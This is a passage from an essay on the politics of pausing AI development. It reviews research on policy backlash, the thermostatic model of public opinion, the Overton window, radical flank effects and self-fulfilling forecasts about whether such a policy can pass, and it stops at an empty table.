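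Karnofsky prefers to start with companies' commitments to pause under stated conditions, partly because people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on such conditions. These commitments also let companies keep building, which suits the financial interest he discloses in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. His statement that the world should pause now goes against that interest, so it is better evidence of what he believes than his preference for commitments.

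### Did gay rights victories turn the public against them?

Advocates of gay rights in the United States heard for years that moving too fast would turn the public against them. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested this claim in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*. They count a change in public opinion as backlash only if it is large, lasting and hostile to the policy or group concerned, and follows an event that challenges the existing order.

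*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports an experiment in which 2,402 people recruited online were each randomly assigned one of four invented news stories. In one story a court in Oregon legalised same-sex marriage, and in another the state legislature did. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, the control, was about gun policy. Participants then answered questions about their support for same-sex marriage, how much the issue mattered to them, and how warmly they felt toward gay men and lesbians. The stories about gay rights did not turn participants against gay rights, even evangelical Christians and people who strongly favour social hierarchy.

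Invented stories might not upset anyone much, so the researchers also used a real event. On 26 June 2013 the Supreme Court issued two major rulings in favour of same-sex couples. The researchers surveyed a new group immediately afterwards and again found no meaningful change. But this second survey ran for only three days, according to UCI (2015), the University of California campus where one of them teaches, so it could detect a sudden surge of hostility but not one that built up over months of campaigning.

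Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, and voters removed three of its judges the following year. News organisations presented this as a classic case of backlash. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, attribute it instead to leaders and organisations that already opposed gay rights and mobilised people who agreed with them. They base this on campaign donations in Iowa and other states, and on how many voters skipped the judges' part of the ballot. A policy may therefore provoke a *counter-mobilisation*, in which existing opponents organise, without changing many people's minds. The paper also lists studies that found public support falling, for example after the US Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in 2003.

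The judges lost their jobs whether or not opinion had changed, and other judges could have learned to be more cautious. But same-sex marriage remained legal in Iowa and became legal nationwide in 2015. A policy's supporters can suffer a painful defeat without being worse off for having tried, and it may take years to find out whether they are.

### Ontario's wind farms

A popular policy can also lose a government votes. In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario passed a law that helped companies build wind farms and took away local governments' power to stop them. In a poll the following year, 90% of people supported wind energy in their region. Yet more than 50 groups organised against the governing Liberal Party over the policy.

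Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, estimated how much support this lost the Liberals at the 2011 election. Companies had chosen sites mainly for wind and available land, so places with and without turbines were otherwise similar enough to compare. Stokes tracked voting in the same small areas over several elections, and also used wind speed to predict where turbines would go, since wind speed has little to do with an area's politics. In areas with a built or proposed turbine, the Liberals' share of the vote fell by 4 to 10% compared with similar areas, and the effect reached about three kilometres from the turbines. Losses were larger where turbines were already standing (Stokes, *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished*, LSE, 2015).

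The total loss was only about 6,050 votes across the province. But the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed the wind farms, and the government then effectively stopped approving new ones. Politicians may have responded more to the newspapers' explanation than to the number of votes lost. Most of the lost votes came from existing voters who switched parties, and the national Liberal Party, which had no say over the policy, lost little support in the same places.

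Ontario is better evidence of backlash than most cases because Stokes could estimate how the same places would have voted without turbines. The result may not apply elsewhere. In the United States, wind farms appear to have helped the Democrats, raising their vote share by about 1.7 percentage points for each additional 100 megawatts of capacity. The difference may be because American communities received more of the money, or because Ontario's residents resented having no say.

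Unlike Ontario's policy, a data-center moratorium would spare nearby residents a burden, in this case noise and demand on the electricity grid, so they are more likely to welcome it than to vote against it. The biggest losers would be AI companies, their investors and construction workers. Investors are too few and spread out to have much influence as voters, but they can still have influence as donors. On this reasoning, backlash against an American pause would come mostly through money and lobbying.

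### What happened after California's safety bill

California's SB 1047 was the best-known American attempt to pass strict AI safety rules before 2026. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety plans and a way to shut down their models, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

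Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown requirement. Wiener got much less than he had first asked for, but California had stronger rules at the end of 2025 than when he began. In California, the defeat did not leave supporters of AI safety law worse off.

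National opposition to AI rules grew over the same period. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. In December President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold federal money from them. The opinion article *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) describes the order as a victory for industry lobbyists.

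Both were counter-mobilisations, but it is unclear whether SB 1047 caused them. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, and an industry growing this quickly would probably have built a political operation anyway. Opposition can also motivate a policy's supporters. In early 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group that supports AI safeguards, which it might not have done without a rival fund.

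The data-center bill met resistance faster, with moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejecting it within hours. Leicht predicts that condemning a pause will become an easy way for lawmakers to show that they are not hostile to technology. If they condemn the pause and then vote for audits, safety campaigners have lost little. It would count as backlash if senators who had been willing to support audits came to see any AI safety bill as part of the same cause.

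Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one on gay rights, randomly assigning people to read about a proposed pause, a proposed audit law or an unrelated subject, then asking how much they trust safety researchers and whether they support audits. The researchers should repeat these questions some months later and include legislative staff as well as the public, since the Iowa case suggests that organised insiders may matter more than average opinion.

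### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have another explanation for why opinion can move against a policy once a government adopts it. In the *thermostatic model*, people ask for more or less policy than they have, as someone in a cold room asks for more heat without naming a temperature. The model's simplest form is R = P* − P, where P* is the level of policy that the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the demand for more.

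Suppose the public would like AI regulation at 6 on a scale of 10 and the law is at 2, so demand for more is 4. If Congress raises the level to 5, demand falls to 1, and polls will show far fewer people wanting stricter rules. People have received most of what they wanted and may strongly support the new law, so this drop isn't backlash. If Congress goes to 9, demand becomes −3, and a candidate who promises to loosen the rules will have an advantage.

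Studies support the model for spending on defence and several social programmes. A researcher in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* says the pattern holds on average over decades in large, prominent policy areas, but not always. Voters may find it harder to tell how strict AI rules are than to notice that defence spending has risen.

The model predicts that failed proposals should not move opinion much, since they leave actual policy (P) unchanged. Campaigning for a pause would then be much less risky than enacting one. The model also predicts that a pause is more likely than an audit law to go further than the public wants, unless something frightening has raised the level of regulation people prefer (P*). Removing rules, as Trump's order on state laws was meant to do, should increase demand for them. To distinguish this thermostat effect from backlash,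 pollsters have to ask people whether they would keep the existing law, as well as whether they want more regulation.

### Losing credibility after a false alarm

*We're Not Ready* raises the worry that, after a pause, people might conclude that its advocates had "cried wolf". If a government stopped AI development for a year and nothing terrible happened, the public might decide that the danger had never been real.

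It would be a mistake to conclude from a quiet year during a pause that the danger was never real, because we should also expect a quiet year if the pause worked. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, a pause has a 95% chance of preventing disaster for a year. If there is no danger, a quiet year is certain. By Bayes' rule, a quiet year should lower their estimate that the danger is real only to 0.95 / 1.95, or about 49%.

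An ignored warning that gives a date is much riskier for the speaker. Suppose a scientist says that disaster is 90% likely within two years unless developers stop, and they don't stop, but nothing happens in that time. A listener who gave the scientist a 50% chance of being right, and assumed there would be no disaster otherwise, should now lower that chance to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. Campaigners worried about their credibility therefore have more to fear from confident short-term predictions than from getting the pause they ask for.

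People don't always reason like this. Governments and companies spent huge sums repairing computers before 2000, and when few failures followed, many people concluded the problem had been a hoax. The pause's defenders could reduce this risk by saying at the start what they expected researchers to learn from it. If they promised a reliable test for deception in AI systems and researchers produced one, the public could judge the pause by that result instead of by the absence of a disaster.

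### Can a country pause only once?

Some people who think a pause will be necessary still want to wait. They assume that political support for stopping AI is limited and would perhaps last only a few months. If governments use it to pause now, when models are not yet very dangerous, they won't have it later. Waiting would also let safety researchers use more advanced models during the pause.

Others reply that a first pause would make a second one more likely. The belief that a pause is impossible is a major obstacle to support, and one real pause would disprove it. Governments would also have built what a pause requires, such as inspection teams and legal powers. Many people who dislike AI think they have no influence over it, and a successful pause might show them otherwise. Those who make this argument also doubt that governments can wait for the right moment, since laws and treaties take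 time and nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides some evidence for each side. Many governments imposed lockdowns in 2020 with broad public approval, but later lockdowns met much more resistance, and opponents of such measures have since had years to organise. On the other hand, governments now know much more about developing vaccines quickly. A pause on new AI models would disrupt ordinary life far less than a lockdown because people could keep using existing models. Its costs would fall mainly on the industry and on people whose savings depend on technology shares.

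A first pause in AI development can use up investors' patience and legislators' willingness to take on a powerful industry, but registers of AI chips, trained inspectors and trust between governments usually improve with use. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. Testing resumed in 1961, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. This one case can't show that the first pause made the treaty possible, especially since the Cuban missile crisis came between them, but it does show that a failed pause need not prevent a later one.

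An early pause may be worth having even if it uses up credit. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a pause at a more dangerous moment, and pausing now would reduce this to 20%. The expected loss is a tenth of the later pause's value, so pausing now is worthwhile if it does at least a tenth as much good. If pausing now instead raised the chance of the later pause to 45%, it could be worthwhile even if it did no good by itself. Amodei believes a pause in 2023 would have been too early to teach researchers anything. Such a pause could be worthwhile only if it made a later one more likely.

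Opponents of an AI pause can agree that one pause leads to another and see that as the main danger. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear plants for what was meant to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Someone who fears a permanent ban on advanced AI has good reason to resist a three-month one, and becomes harder to persuade each time a campaigner promises that the first pause will make the next one easier.

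## What is the Overton window, and do radical proposals move it?

Some campaigners ask for a pause in AI development without expecting to get one. They hope the demand will make audits or testing rules look mild, so that Congress passes those instead. They often call this moving the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. If the method works, a pause campaign can do good even when a pause has almost no chance of being adopted. Most of the evidence comes from other movements and is more about disruptive protest than bold demands.

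### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he developed what he called the Window of Political Possibilities, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window*. After Overton died in 2003, his colleague Joseph Lehman built a presentation around the idea, and it became known by Overton's name (Lehman 2009).

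The Mackinac Center explains the window with education policy. Its example orders every possible policy from federal control of all schools to no government involvement. Almost no American politician supports either extreme. They support policies in between, such as public school districts, charter schools and regulated private schools, because they can do so without losing elections. The window can widen or move. Alcohol prohibition was once federal law, but today virtually no politician would propose it.

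In this account, the window moves mainly because values and norms change slowly among families, churches, workplaces and the media. Politicians rarely move it themselves, so someone whose idea lies outside it should start by persuading the public, and the politicians will follow. According to Brown, writing on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, Overton thought think tanks should do this work, since there is little point in urging politicians to adopt what voters will not accept.

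Someone who says a policy is outside the window is predicting what would happen to politicians who backed it. The policy may still be excellent, and a legislature may still be able to pass it. The Mackinac Center suggests that people who favour a policy inside the window should ask whether there is a better one outside it. According to an older version of its definition, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, the window depends on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", and those beliefs can be wrong.

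### The popular version

People now use "Overton window" for a different idea, that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, joked that the combative environmentalist David Brower was a blessing, because everyone else seemed reasonable beside him. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman repeat the remark in *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, an article in The Conversation. Sociologists call it a positive *radical flank effect* when a movement's radicals increase support for its moderates, and a negative one when they reduce that support, for example by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

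Overton's method requires people to come to support the policy being proposed. Campaigners for a pause would explain for years why one is needed, until enough voters agreed for a senator to endorse it safely. In the popular version, voters can keep rejecting the pause, but comparing audits with it makes them more willing to accept audits. A poll showing more support for a pause would be evidence that Overton's method was working, while one showing more support for audits would be evidence for the popular version. The two methods can also conflict, because a campaigner who persuades people that only a pause would be safe may convince some of them that audits are worthless.

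### Kingdon's window of time

The political scientist John Kingdon used "window" to mean an opportunity that opens for a short time. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the three separate streams that Kingdon described in his 1984 study of the US federal government. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political situation changes through elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A proposal gets onto the government's agenda when all three streams come together during a policy window, often after a crisis.

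Cairney (2018) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that a workable proposal has to exist before attention turns to a problem, because attention shifts suddenly and proposals take years to develop. Advocates also spend those years "softening up" the people who will have to accept the proposal. Kingdon compared such advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave, though Cairney adds that in smaller governments they can do more to create the wave.

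Germany's reaction to the 2011 Fukushima accident fits this account. A 2002 law had committed the country to giving up nuclear power, though Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of the plants only months before the accident. Germany could therefore return to a policy it had already worked out, while France kept its reactors. Signé reports that the political scientist Thomas Birkland similarly found that disasters open windows only in some circumstances, such as when organised groups are ready to act.

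Kingdon's account gives safety researchers a reason to draft treaties and design inspections that no government wants yet. It also makes it more important which policies they draft. Leicht expects some pause advocates to say that they are preparing for the aftermath of a serious AI accident, and he replies that this does not justify promoting a harmful policy in the meantime. If the only bill ready after such an accident were an American ban on data centers, Congress might pass it. Preparing a better bill would take little work, so it would make sense even for people who think it will probably never be needed.

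A proposal that reaches the agenda may also fail to become law. Signé describes later revisions of Kingdon's theory that add a bargaining stage proposals must pass through, where vetoes and party numbers matter. Kingdon's theory can fit almost any history, and critics have asked whether anyone could prove it wrong.

### What the Overton window leaves out

Politicians answer to several groups, each with its own window. A senator has to think about primary voters, general-election voters, donors and colleagues. Senator Sanders can propose a data-center ban with little political risk, while a moderate from a closely divided state might lose an election over it. A joint halt with China would also have to be acceptable to leaders in Beijing, who do not face competitive elections.

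School policies can be placed on a single line because they differ mainly in how much the government controls. AI pauses differ in who stops, for how long and under what enforcement, so it is hard to say whether a permanent ban in one country is more extreme than a two-year halt in all of them, or which would make an audit law look moderate.

An acceptable policy can still fail because nobody is asking for it. Few voters would punish or reward a senator for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which Signé describes, compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Attention in Congress followed public discussion of AI's economic effects, but not discussion of its ethics.

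The idea also becomes circular when people infer the window from what legislatures have passed. They say no pause has passed because a pause was outside the window, but their only evidence that it was outside is that none has passed. To avoid this, researchers need separate evidence of how many votes politicians lose by supporting a pause. They could show voters pairs of invented candidates who differ only in whether they support one, and compare how many votes each gets. They could also ask legislators to predict the result, which would show whether politicians misjudge the window.

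### Money for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who introduced the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, studied whether Black radicals had damaged the American civil rights movement, as many people believed. Morgan (1990) reviews his book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and collected figures on what each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside supporters, including churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government.

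The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups on the list, generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had frightened white donors into supporting moderates instead of turning them against the movement. He also pointed to the major laws of the period, including the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met demands that moderates had made for years.

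Morgan recommends the book but finds the evidence imperfect. Haines estimated or left blank 46% of the income figures. He credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, yet neither is among the seven groups. It is also hard to infer cause from the trend, because donations to moderates would probably have risen in those years anyway as television brought the movement into people's homes, and there is no similar movement without radicals for comparison.

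### Radical tactics or radical aims?

An experiment can supply the missing comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was peaceful and moderate. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately to tell which affected support for the second.

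In the climate change experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group stayed the same in every version. Average support for it was as follows, with higher numbers meaning more support.

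| First group's tactics | First group has moderate aims | First group has radical aims |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Damage and stone-throwing | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Extreme tactics by the first group raised overall support for the second group from 69.3 to 73.2, because the second group seemed less radical by contrast and participants identified with it more. Radical aims made no detectable difference. The animal rights experiment had similar results. A group that blocked traffic and poured blood on meat trucks increased support for a peaceful group, but a group that wanted to end all use of animals for food did not. The gain from extreme tactics was small in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average supporter from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

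Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. They also acknowledge that their design favours a positive effect, because reading about the groups one after the other invites participants to compare them. In real politics, opponents work hard to persuade the public that the moderates and the radicals are the same people.

The stone-throwers made a peaceful organisation more popular, but neither experiment found any change in support for wider goals, such as climate policy. Legislators vote on policies, so making an organisation more popular is at most an indirect way of moving the Overton window. Participants also liked the radicals much less when either their aims or their tactics were extreme.

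This fits poorly with the popular version as applied to AI. Pause campaigners are radical mostly in what they ask for, and most of them march, lobby and write to get it. If their movement worked like the two in these experiments, asking for a pause would do little to make a group that asks for audits more popular. But participants judged organisations rather than bills, so a demand for a pause might still affect how strict an audit law seems. An experiment could test for both this effect and backlash by asking people about audits after they had read about a pause.

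### Null and negative results

Later studies show how much the effect varies. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave participants invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. In a British study of 485 people, about a university's catering, support for a peaceful group rose by half a standard deviation when the other group was violent. In an American study of 455 people, about a ban on fracking, support for the peaceful group did not rise significantly overall, but it did among people who already sympathised with environmentalism. The violent group lost support when readers could compare it with a peaceful one.

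Dasch and colleagues also list studies in which radicals hurt their own cause. Violent protests in the 1960s shifted American news coverage from civil rights toward social control and led more white voters to choose Republicans. A sudden riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. Green parties lost votes near places where activists had sabotaged property. Another comparison of protest campaigns found no significant effect in either direction.

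Extreme tactics can reduce support for a cause as well as for the activists who use them. Across three experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property lowered support for a cause because fewer people identified with the movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on more recent studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, which found that disruptive climate protest alienated people from the activists but not from climate action generally. The results may differ partly because people know some issues better than others. Most people already have an opinion about climate change, and one blocked road is unlikely to change it, but many don't yet have a firm view about pausing AI.

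### A week on the M25

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. The research organisation Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample just before the protests, then 1,415 of the same people afterwards. The researchers wanted to see how the protests affected public attitudes to Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group.

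Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which is what a positive radical flank effect would produce. Support for climate policies also rose, but that rise was not positively linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil. People who already disliked moderate environmentalists showed weak signs of disliking them more.

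The United Nations climate conference COP27 opened the day before the protests, which makes their effect harder to isolate. Social Change Lab attributes the general rise in support for climate policy to the conference, but argues that the conference can't explain everything, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth in particular. This is only a partial answer, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil, the conference and probably Friends of the Earth. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have made the moderate one look better. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, which used media analysis as well as surveys, found that Just Stop Oil got a great deal of coverage but had limited success beyond that.

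### The fossil-fuel divestment campaign

The best case for radical demands, as opposed to radical tactics, comes from climate politics. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org began urging universities to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies, which McKibben called "Public Enemy Number One". Few institutions sold, and share prices hardly moved. Schifeling and Hoffman nevertheless consider the campaign a success, based on their software analysis of topics in 42,000 news articles published between 2011 and 2015.

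Discussion of divestment spread quickly. Previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax and a global carbon budget, gained ground. Business publications began writing about "stranded assets", oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. Activists had presented investment in fossil fuels as a moral wrong, and investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were soon discussing it as a financial risk. But Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism itself, had far less influence on the debate.

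The order of events is less favourable to the campaign, because the moderate idea came before the radical demand. Carbon Tracker, a group of financial analysts in London, published a report on unburnable carbon in 2011, and McKibben relied on it in the article that launched the campaign. The campaign may have made the idea famous, which would be an important achievement, but that is closer to Kingdon's account, in which an existing proposal gains support when the opportunity arises. Governments were also preparing for the Paris climate conference of 2015, which would have brought carbon budgets into the news even without 350.org.

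For AI, this suggests that a pause campaign is most likely to help moderates who already have a specific proposal. A senator alarmed by talk of a pause could turn at once to an audit law if one had been drafted, but otherwise she might just wait for the alarm to pass.

### What people will say in public

Opinions can also become acceptable without anybody changing their mind. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area and offered them money if they allowed the researchers to donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half of them believed that others in the area might see their choice. The researchers also truthfully told some participants that Donald Trump had won the 2016 election in the metropolitan area, and others that Hillary Clinton had won it in the county.

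| What participants heard | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump removed the gap between private and public behaviour, a change of 12 percentage points. It hardly changed private donations, so participants had not become more hostile to immigrants. They had learned that more of their neighbours might agree with them. In a further experiment, Democrats shared money with people who had made such donations. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, perhaps because they attributed the donation to social pressure.

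Bursztyn and colleagues connect their results to the familiar problem that people often keep quiet because they overestimate how many others disagree with them. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Congressional staff who privately favour strict rules on AI could likewise be keeping quiet because they assume their colleagues would laugh at the idea. Good evidence that many colleagues agree could lead them to speak up within weeks.

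People in Pittsburgh behaved differently when told how common a view was. A demand from a small group with unusual opinions doesn't show how common a view is, and might even suggest that nobody respectable agrees. A reliable poll of voters or a statement by a well-known conservative might do more than a march to widen the range of things a nervous member of Congress can safely say.

### Are there moderates for pause advocates to help?

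Leicht argues that the radical flank effect cannot help AI safety, because the effect needs moderates who share the radicals' goals but propose gentler means. Senators Warner and Fetterman offered no milder version of the data-center bill, and Leicht quotes moderate critics who called it "idiocy" and "China First." To him, Senator Elissa Slotkin's own AI proposal barely seems to concern the same problems.

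He adds that climate activists gain if a moderate adopts almost any measure that cuts emissions. But moderates who borrow from the movement against AI will probably take the popular worry about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk, which seems eccentric to many voters.

One reply is that radicals can help even moderates who condemn them. Simpson and colleagues think the effect they found might have been stronger if the moderate groups had openly distanced themselves from the radicals. Leicht expects senators to condemn the pause to show that they are not hostile to technology. If they do, the pause campaign may give them the political cover to vote for audits, which are part of Leicht's own plan.

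Another reply is that moderates can appear later. Leicht wrote months before Amodei called for a slower pace, and Amodei's proposals for outside testing and a waiting period are a gentler policy aimed at the same danger. This doesn't show that pause campaigners helped produce these proposals, since the developments that alarmed Amodei would have worried him even without protests.

The point about translation is harder to answer. Schiff's finding that Congress follows the public on AI's economic effects but not on its ethics is some evidence for it. Campaigners can reply that a law passed out of concern for jobs might still include something useful for safety, such as a register of large data centers. But safety campaigners can influence what the law includes only if they help draft it.

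Leicht accepts that good policy is usually accompanied by more extreme ideas, and that until recently Congress heard mainly from moderate safety advocates and opponents of any regulation. He would find the Overton window argument more convincing if the radical proposal were sounder and less closely tied to the political fringes. A draft treaty among the leading AI powers, presented by former arms-control negotiators, would answer much of that objection, but a ban on building data centers would not.

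### The comparison with animal welfare

Supporters and opponents of pause campaigns both cite the animal movement. Groups such as PETA want people to stop using animals and have often used shocking publicity. Mercy For Animals and The Humane League have mostly asked companies and governments for limited reforms, such as ending cages for egg-laying hens. Many large food companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, and in 2018 California's voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. People who prefer modest demands say the groups seeking limited reforms succeeded because they asked for things the public already supported and companies could accept.

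That history doesn't show whether the radicals helped, because radical and moderate groups worked at the same time. A supermarket executive may have agreed to cage-free eggs partly because the alternative was years of protest outside the shops. The animal-rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues is evidence against the idea that radical aims alone helped the moderates. Participants supported the moderate group about equally whether they had first read about a group trying to improve farms or one trying to end meat-eating.

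The animal movement also has the friendly moderates that Leicht cannot find for AI. Many people who campaign against cages would like factory farming to end, and every hen that leaves a cage is a gain even if nothing else changes. A supermarket can switch to cage-free eggs without waiting for its rivals, while an AI company that pauses alone may fall behind.

The nearest equivalents in AI policy are rules that do some good by themselves, such as requirements to report serious incidents and protections for whistleblowers, both of which California enacted in 2025. Campaigners can win these with modest demands and little help from a radical flank. But while cage-free pledges from ten companies do roughly ten times as much good as a pledge from one, incident reports would not add up to a pause however many companies filed them, because a pause would still need the leading countries to agree to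 stop.

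## When does a forecast that a policy is infeasible make itself true?

A *self-fulfilling forecast* comes true because people believed it and acted on it. Some pessimistic forecasts about AI policy may be self-fulfilling. A pause by the leading AI countries, for example, would need each government to expect the others to keep to it, so forecasts of what the others will do can affect whether any of them agrees. If every government believes that nobody will pause, that belief may be the main reason nobody does. Other pessimistic forecasts would come true whatever anyone believed, and it would be unfair to blame the forecaster for those.

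### Merton's bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) describes an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to join the queue, and within days the bank fails. Merton calls this a "reign of error", because the people who spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

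Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. He also gives an example closer to AI policy, in which officials in two countries become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each government builds up its weapons as a defence, the other takes this as a threat and arms in turn, and war becomes more likely.

Merton writes that a self-fulfilling prophecy is "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation". If a bank had already lost its depositors' money, a rumour that it was insolvent would have been correct, and the bank would have failed anyway. So when a bill fails after every commentator said it would, the failure does not show whether the commentators contributed to it. We need to know what would have happened if legislators had expected the bill to pass.

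A forecast can also make itself true without making the policy infeasible, as when senators who want a pause vote against it because they have heard that it cannot pass. Over a longer period, though, a mistaken belief can create a real obstacle. If governments are convinced that no inspector could ever detect a secret training run, they may not fund work on inspection methods. Ten years later, an enforceable treaty would be infeasible because nobody had developed those methods. The belief would not have made the treaty infeasible if a hard constraint had ruled out detection all along.

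### Can a forecast be right if people react to it?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because people would react to any forecast they took seriously and so change the outcome. If the forecaster allowed for this reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on forever. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that this regress can end, as did Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year.

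Their argument is easy to adapt to a policy. Let *s* be the chance of adoption that people believe in, and F(*s*) the chance that results when they believe it. A published forecast is consistent if F(*s*) = *s*. On a square graph with *s* along the bottom and F(*s*) up the side, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve for F starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast at that point will be correct even after people have heard it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that, with a single quantity to predict, this follows from the intermediate value theorem.

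The curve may also meet the diagonal several times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

F(*s*) = 0.1 + 0.8(3*s*² − 2*s*³).

A pause then has a 10% chance if everyone is certain it will fail and a 90% chance if everyone is certain it will pass. The equation F(*s*) = *s* has three solutions, at about 15%, 50% and 85%. A forecaster could therefore publish either 15% or 85% and be right about the same bill and the same politicians.

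The 50% forecast is unstable. If people come to believe 45%, the true chance falls to 44%. If they then revise their belief to 44%, the chance falls to about 43%, and so on down to 15%. A belief slightly above 50% climbs to 85% in the same way. Small events, such as one senator's early endorsement, could therefore have large effects when opinion is near 50%, but very little effect once it has settled at 15% or 85%.

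Accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to prefer 85% to 15%. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting adoption as 1 and failure as 0. The expected penalty is about 0.13 for both forecasts. The policy is much more likely to be adopted under one forecast than the other, but someone comparing the scores could not tell which forecast had been better for it.

If the curve jumps, there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose opponents ignore a bill while forecasters put its chances below 50%, but spend heavily to defeat it once the forecast reaches 50%. If the bill has an 80% chance of passing when opponents ignore it and a 20% chance when they fight it, every number a forecaster could publish is wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can deal with such jumps by randomising. A forecaster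 could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49% or 50%, and bills like this one would then pass half the time, roughly as forecast. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them, so they may not be useful.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argues that most forecasts that defeat themselves have at least one version that would have been correct. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find that version, the forecaster would have to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Nobody has worked out F for a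 pause in AI development, but the mathematics still shows that a pessimistic forecast can be correct about a policy that would have passed if people had expected it to.

### A bill that passes only if legislators expect it to

Suppose that a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Ten members will back it regardless. Sixty like the bill but don't want to be seen supporting one that fails, so they will back it only if they expect at least 50 backers. Thirty will never back it. If everyone believes the published forecast, a forecast of 10 backers leads to 10 votes and the bill fails, while a forecast of 70 leads to 70 votes and it passes.

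| Forecast number of backers | Actual number of backers | Was the forecast right? | Does the bill pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
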